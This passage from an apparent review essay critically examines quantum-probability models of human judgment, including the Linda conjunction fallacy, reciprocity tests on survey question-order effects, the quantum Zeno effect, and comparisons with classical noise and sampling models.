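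The conjunction fallacy about Linda works the same way. Pothos and Busemeyer illustrate the quantum account with a plane in which people project their state first onto "feminist" and then onto "bank teller". If the feminist direction is 9 degrees from the state and the bank-teller direction is another 72 degrees past that, the probability of "bank teller" is $\cos^2 81° \approx 0.024$, and the probability of "feminist and then bank teller" is $\cos^2 9° \times \cos^2 72° \approx 0.093$.

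The path through "not feminist" has probability 0.022, so the two paths add up to 0.115. The interference term is −0.091, the most negative value possible for these paths. The fallacy occurs only when the negative term is larger in magnitude than the path through "not feminist", which puts the bank-teller probability below that of the conjunction. If the phase is free, the same two paths allow any bank-teller probability from 0.024 to 0.206, and the fallacy appears only for phases above about 104 degrees.

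The plane without a free phase makes a prediction because its two angles determine three probabilities. If someone gives 0.024 to "bank teller" and 0.093 to the conjunction, and considers "feminist" the more likely trait, the model predicts 0.976 for "feminist". Adding a free phase removes this prediction. If the person gives 0.80 to "feminist" instead, a phase of about 163 degrees fits all three judgments.

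Whatever the phase, the conjunction can't be more probable than the trait that the person considers first, because a projection never lengthens an arrow. The model also has to specify which trait comes first. If "bank teller" does, the conjunction has a probability of only 0.002 and there is no fallacy. Busemeyer and his colleagues assume that people start with the likelier trait. Applying this rule to every story is less arbitrary than choosing the order separately for each one.

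### Reciprocity in the surveys

A model in which every answer is a single direction implies reciprocity, which *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* tested systematically. For two yes-or-no questions, A and B, reciprocity requires four conditional rates to be equal: yes to B after yes to A, no to B after no to A, yes to A after yes to B, and no to A after no to B. In the Clinton–Gore poll, these rates are 0.92, 0.62, 0.74 and 0.89.

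*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* compares the four rates in pairs for 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments, most of which Wang and colleagues had used to support the quantum model. At least one comparison fails in 65 of the 72 data sets, when about four would be expected to fail by chance. The seven data sets that pass show no order effect, so they don't need a quantum model. The result therefore rules out the simple quantum models for every data set that shows an order effect.

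The paper overstates how many models the test covers. It argues that the equations also hold when the angle between the questions differs from person to person, because they hold for each person and averaging preserves them. But a survey's conditional rate counts only the people who gave a given answer to the first question, so it is not a plain average over everybody.

Suppose that half of the respondents treat A and B as the same question and would say yes to both. The other half are certain to say no to A, and for them the two questions are 45 degrees apart. If A comes first, 100 per cent of those who say yes to A then say yes to B, but only 50 per cent of those who say no to A then say no to B, even though each person obeys reciprocity. The test therefore refutes simple models in which everyone shares one angle. A modeller can keep the simple model for each person by letting the angle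 vary between people, but this adds parameters.

Modellers usually avoid the reciprocity law by representing each answer as a subspace with more than one dimension. Pothos and Busemeyer correctly reply to the reciprocity results that the law applies only to single directions, and that the published model of the conjunction fallacy never relied on those. Many modellers had already treated the two-dimensional model as a toy. But *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* argues that the extra dimensions need their own justification. In physics, a symmetry explains why several states share one measured value, and a magnetic field can separate them. In psychology, the extra directions inside "yes" should correspond to answers to finer questions. If someone found those questions, the answers to them would be single directions, and the reciprocity law would apply.

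Nobody has identified such elementary questions for Linda or for the polls. The quantum model of similarity comes closer, because its number of dimensions represents how much people know about something. People rate Korea as more similar to China than China is to Korea, and the model explains this by giving China a larger subspace, since people know more about it. An experimenter could measure that knowledge separately and predict which comparisons will be asymmetric.

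### Asking about Linda in both orders

Incompatible questions have to produce order effects, so the quantum account of the conjunction fallacy makes predictions about an experiment that nobody had run when the account was proposed. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, ran it. Students read a short story and answered two yes-or-no questions, with the order depending on the group. There were four stories:

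- Linda might be a feminist and a bank teller.
- Bill, who is intelligent but unimaginative, might be an accountant and play jazz.
- Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, might have had a heart attack and be over 55.
- K., a Russian woman, might live in New York and be an interpreter.

In the first experiment, 496 unpaid students answered on paper about Mr F. and Bill. In the second, 302 paid students answered about all four stories on computers. In the third, 354 unpaid students answered about Linda only. Reciprocity failed in all seven tasks, even after a strict correction for 42 comparisons.

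Two further tests apply to projective models of any dimension. The first, the QQ equality, clearly failed for Linda in the third experiment, where 45 per cent of people gave matching answers when the bank-teller question came first and 65 per cent when it came second. The other six tasks showed no significant violation after correction, though Linda in the second experiment and Bill in the first would also fail without it.

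The second test is for an order effect, which appeared clearly in two tasks. To establish its absence elsewhere, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues checked whether the confidence intervals for the shifts lay entirely within 10 points of zero. They concluded that K. and the paid version of Mr F. showed no order effect. Counting the QQ failure, three of the seven tasks refuted all the models.

The two verdicts of "no order effect" are unsupported, which leaves only one of the three refutations. The method calls for a 90 per cent interval, but the paper's formula uses the 90th percentile of the normal distribution, which gives an 80 per cent interval. Recalculated from the published counts, the 90 per cent intervals extend to about 11 points for K. and 12 points for Mr F. The margin is also too wide for this purpose, because in the plane with angles of 9 and 72 degrees, asking one question first shifts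 the answers to the other by only 9 points, and that is enough to produce the fallacy.

The same counts allow a more direct test. On the quantum account, the fallacy occurs because "feminist, then bank teller" is more probable than "bank teller" on its own. The experiment measured the first probability as the share of people who said yes to both traits when asked about the likelier one first, and the second as the share who said yes to the less likely trait when asked about it first.

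| Task | Less likely trait, asked first | Yes to both, likelier trait first | Change in matching answers between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr F., paper | 25% | 11% | 1 point |
| Bill, paper | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| K., paid | 17% | 7% | 2 points |
| Mr F., paid | 16% | 10% | 4 points |
| Bill, paid | 21% | 6% | 1 point |
| Linda, paid | 1% | 3% | 13 points |
| Linda, unpaid | 8% | 3% | 20 points |

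In six of the seven tasks, fewer people said yes to both traits than to the less likely trait alone. The exception was Linda in the paid experiment, where four people said yes to both and two said yes to the less likely trait alone. When the experimenters made people go through the steps that supposedly cause the conjunction fallacy, the fallacy did not appear.

A quantum modeller could answer that the model describes how probable something seems, not whether people say yes. Someone who gives Linda a 9 per cent chance of being a feminist bank teller would still answer no if asked whether she is one. This reading is reasonable for these stories, but when the same theory is applied to opinion polls, its probabilities stand for the share of people who say yes. A modeller who wants both readings needs a rule for when each applies.

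Other evidence supports the link between conjunction fallacies and order effects. Pothos and Busemeyer report that James Yearsley and Jennifer Trueblood found the two together in 2018, as the model predicts, and that the size of the fallacies stayed within the model's limits. The disagreement is therefore partly about which stories and kinds of response the model covers.

Yukalov and Sornette's second requirement is also a problem here. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that unfamiliar topics and low effort make people treat questions as incompatible, which researchers could test in advance. But people also commit the fallacy when judging whether a Scandinavian person has blond hair and blue eyes, two questions that anyone could settle by looking. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that people mistakenly represent these questions as incompatible. If the fallacy is the evidence for incompatibility, the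 model can't predict where the fallacy will occur.

### Predictions that came before the data

The QQ equality escapes the charge of fitting, and so do some other predictions of the theory.

One prediction made without fitted parameters concerns the Ellsberg paradox. People prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than on an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. In 2017 the economists Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami calculated what known chance of winning people would find as attractive as a bet on the unknown urn. They used quantum probability and assumed that possibilities are equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. Their values agreed well with earlier measurements. Unlike a fitted phase, this prediction could have failed. But it tests the quantum rules and the equal-likelihood assumption together, and classical theories that give uncertain events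 more or less weight also describe this aversion.

Quantum models predict that asking for a judgment more often slows a change of opinion, which is called the quantum Zeno effect. Suppose that evidence in a criminal case gradually rotates a juror's state by 90 degrees, from "innocent" to "guilty". If someone asks for a verdict only at the end, the juror says "guilty". If someone asks after every 30 degrees, each "innocent" returns the state to its starting direction, and the juror says "innocent" all three times with probability $(\cos^2 30°)^3 \approx 0.42$. With nine evenly spaced questions, the probability of answering "innocent" every time rises to 0.76. Yearsley and Pothos tested this in 2016 by presenting a sequence of evidence about a defendant whom participants first assumed to be innocent. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, the quantum model reproduced the effect, while a Bayesian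 updating model did not.

The same review describes a similar prediction about ratings. People saw pairs of strongly positive or negative stimuli and always rated the second one, but rated the first only half the time. The model predicted that rating the first would make the second rating more extreme, and several experiments found this.

Bayesian updating also has difficulty when people first rule out a suspect and later change their minds, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Even if the starting probability is one in a thousand, the evidence must be about a thousand times likelier if the suspect is guilty than if innocent to make the odds even. Basieva and colleagues found in two experiments that later evidence moved people from very low probabilities to high ones. Their quantum model allowed this because earlier judgments change the state,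 but a Bayesian model with a tiny starting probability could not reproduce the change.

These successes support the idea that a judgment alters the person who makes it. They are weaker evidence for quantum theory, because the losing models were Bayesian ones in which answering changes nothing. A juror described by a classical model would also change her mind more slowly if she became more committed to "innocent" each time she said it. Tull and Ozawa proved that every such sequence of answers has a classical model that fits it. The quantum model's advantage is that the projection rule determines the size of the effect once the modeller knows the rotation.

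### Comparisons that penalise flexibility

A flexible model should not be preferred just because it can fit more results. A common correction is the Bayes factor, which compares models by how well each predicts the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allowed in advance. A model that could have fit anything spreads its probability over many results, so it gains little support when any one of them occurs.

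For example, suppose that two paths to an option each have probability 0.25, and that 100 people choose without answering the intermediate question. A classical model in which asking the question has no effect predicts that half of them will choose the option. A quantum model with a free phase, where every phase is equally likely, allows any rate from 0 to 1. If exactly 50 people choose the option, the data are about 13 times more probable under the classical model. If 70 people do, the data are about 300 times more probable under the quantum model. The free phase therefore counts against the quantum model only when the observed rate is close to 0.5.

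The result also depends on which classical model is used for comparison. A third model allows the question to change people by ordinary means and treats every rate as equally likely, so it gives each count from 0 to 100 people a probability of 1/101. For 70 people, this is about 1.4 times the quantum model's probability, so the factor of 300 arose because the first classical model predicted the result poorly.

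In 2015, Busemeyer, Wang and Richard Shiffrin applied Bayesian model comparison to dynamic inconsistency, where people plan to take or refuse a second gamble but change their minds after playing the first. The comparison favoured a quantum model over one from standard decision theory. Because the method penalises flexibility the data don't require, this result is stronger evidence than a close fit alone, but only against that one rival.

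Peter Kvam and colleagues compared models of choice and confidence in the same year. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then rated their confidence. On some trials they also had to choose a direction before the rating, and their confidence ratings on those trials were less extreme. In the classical random-walk model, a person always has a definite level of evidence, and reporting a choice doesn't disturb it, so ratings averaged over the choices should match those from trials without a choice. In the quantum version, choosing turns an indefinite state into a definite one, which changes the ratings. Kvam and colleagues found that the results supported the quantum walk. The contrast is the same as in the face experiment, but with confidence as the second answer. They did not test a classical walk in which choosing makes people reconsider the evidence. Broekaert and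 colleagues' comparison for the two-stage gamble has the same limitation.

### Noise and sampling

The strongest classical competitors to quantum models of probability judgment are models of imperfect memory, such as the noise model in *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012). If people misread each remembered case with probability $d$, their average estimate of a probability $p$ is $p(1-2d) + d$, which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones.

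This formula explains several findings. People's estimates avoid the extremes of 0 and 1. When people judge $n$ exclusive parts of an event separately, their estimates add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by $(n-1)d$ on average. But their estimates for an event and its complement add up to 1, because the errors cancel. Tversky and Derek Koehler had found both patterns in the sums and needed a separate rule for the second.

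In this model, random errors in recall cause the conjunction fallacy. Suppose that 5 per cent of 50 remembered cases are bank tellers, 4 per cent are feminist bank tellers, and people misread one case in ten. Their estimates then average 14 per cent for bank tellers and 13.2 per cent for feminist bank tellers. Because they query their memory separately for each question, the errors differ, and people judge the conjunction more likely about 40 per cent of the time. The fallacy should be most common when the unlikely trait is rare, the likely trait is common, and the two are strongly linked. Experiments show this pattern.

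Most people commit the fallacy about Linda, which is hard to explain if the error rate is the same for both questions. The average estimate for the conjunction then can't exceed the one for the single trait, so the fallacy shouldn't occur much more than half the time. Pothos and Busemeyer note that such models must also assume that people make more errors with complex events. If the error rate for conjunctions is 20 per cent, the average estimate for feminist bank tellers rises to 22.4 per cent and most people commit the fallacy.

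That assumption is plausible, but it makes the noise model as adjustable as the quantum one. Suppose that people remember no bank tellers like Linda, and misread 2.4 per cent of cases for the simple question and 9.3 per cent for the conjunction. Their average estimates are then 0.024 and 0.093, the same numbers as from the plane. Both theories use two free parameters to reproduce two judgments, so the Linda problem alone can't show which is right.

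The regularities that Costello and Watts found in combinations of judgments are more informative. Pothos and Busemeyer acknowledge that the quantum model doesn't obey these regularities and that nobody has yet answered the challenge. But they object that the noise models treat conditional probabilities differently from one publication to the next and barely account for question order. They also cite experiments that contradict the noise models' predictions about the fallacy.

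Some simpler rivals, such as averaging models, do worse. These models assume that people judge a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, so they predict the conjunction fallacy whether or not the parts are related. People commit the fallacy when Mr F. has had a heart attack and is over 55, but they should be much less prone to it when Mr F. has had a heart attack and a different man, Mr G., is over 55.

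Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater replaced misreading with small samples. In their Bayesian sampler, a person imagines $N$ cases, finds that $k$ of them fit, and reports

$$\frac{k+\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ expresses a prior expectation that keeps small samples from producing extreme answers. The average report is again $p(1-2d)+d$, with $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$. So the two classical models agree on average estimates, and researchers have to look at how much the answers vary to tell the models apart.

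Jiaqi Huang, Busemeyer, Pothos and a colleague responded with the quantum sequential sampler. It combines Bayesian reasoning for compatible questions with quantum reasoning for incompatible ones, and adds a sampling process that turns an inner probability into a reported number. They compared it with the Bayesian sampler on a large new set of probability judgments and argued that theirs is more accurate. Collecting new data for this comparison meets part of Yukalov and Sornette's demand. But the two models differ in their response processes as well as their probability rules. To show that the quantum rules improve accuracy, researchers would have to compare the quantum sequential sampler with a version restricted to compatible questions.

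### Carrying a phase to a new setting

Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) cover decision models in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, a review of quantum ideas in biology. They see the main weaknesses as confusing a formal analogy with a physical mechanism and using models flexible enough to fit existing data without predicting anything distinctive. They recommend that researchers preregister predictions about new data and penalise flexible models.

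Basu (2026), in *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics*, sets a specific condition for interference. People find their way through virtual environments, with landmarks and maps appearing in different orders. In some of the environments, a phase is fitted to the gap between the two sides of the law of total probability. The results support a quantum model only if that phase predicts the gap in the other environments, and does so better than classical models of context and memory. Basu also requires the conditions with and without the intermediate question to match in every other respect, because a question can change how people understand the task.

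The proposed model for route choices has five fitted parameters, which must stay the same across environments. The only results so far come from simulated travellers. When the quantum model generated the data, model comparison on the left-out environments selected it in 85 per cent of data sets with 240 observations for each combination of environment and order, and in 95 per cent with 480. When a classical model with seven parameters generated the data, the comparison never selected the quantum model. The design can therefore tell these two models apart, but it hasn't been tested against other classical models or with data from people.

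The disjunction experiments allow a rough version of Basu's test. Tversky and Shafir's original gamble requires a phase of about 116 degrees. Broekaert and colleagues used the same stakes, and their participants who saw the unknown version first played 58 per cent of the time after a win and 65 per cent after a loss. Carrying the phase over gives a prediction for the unknown case of

$$0.29 + 0.325 + 2\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.325}\,\cos 116° \approx 0.35.$$

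The participants actually played 70 per cent of the time. Averaging the two known rates without interference gives about 62 per cent, which is much closer. The two experiments differed in their participants and in the order of the questions, so a modeller could let the phase depend on either. To test that idea in the next experiment, the modeller would have to specify the dependence before collecting the data.
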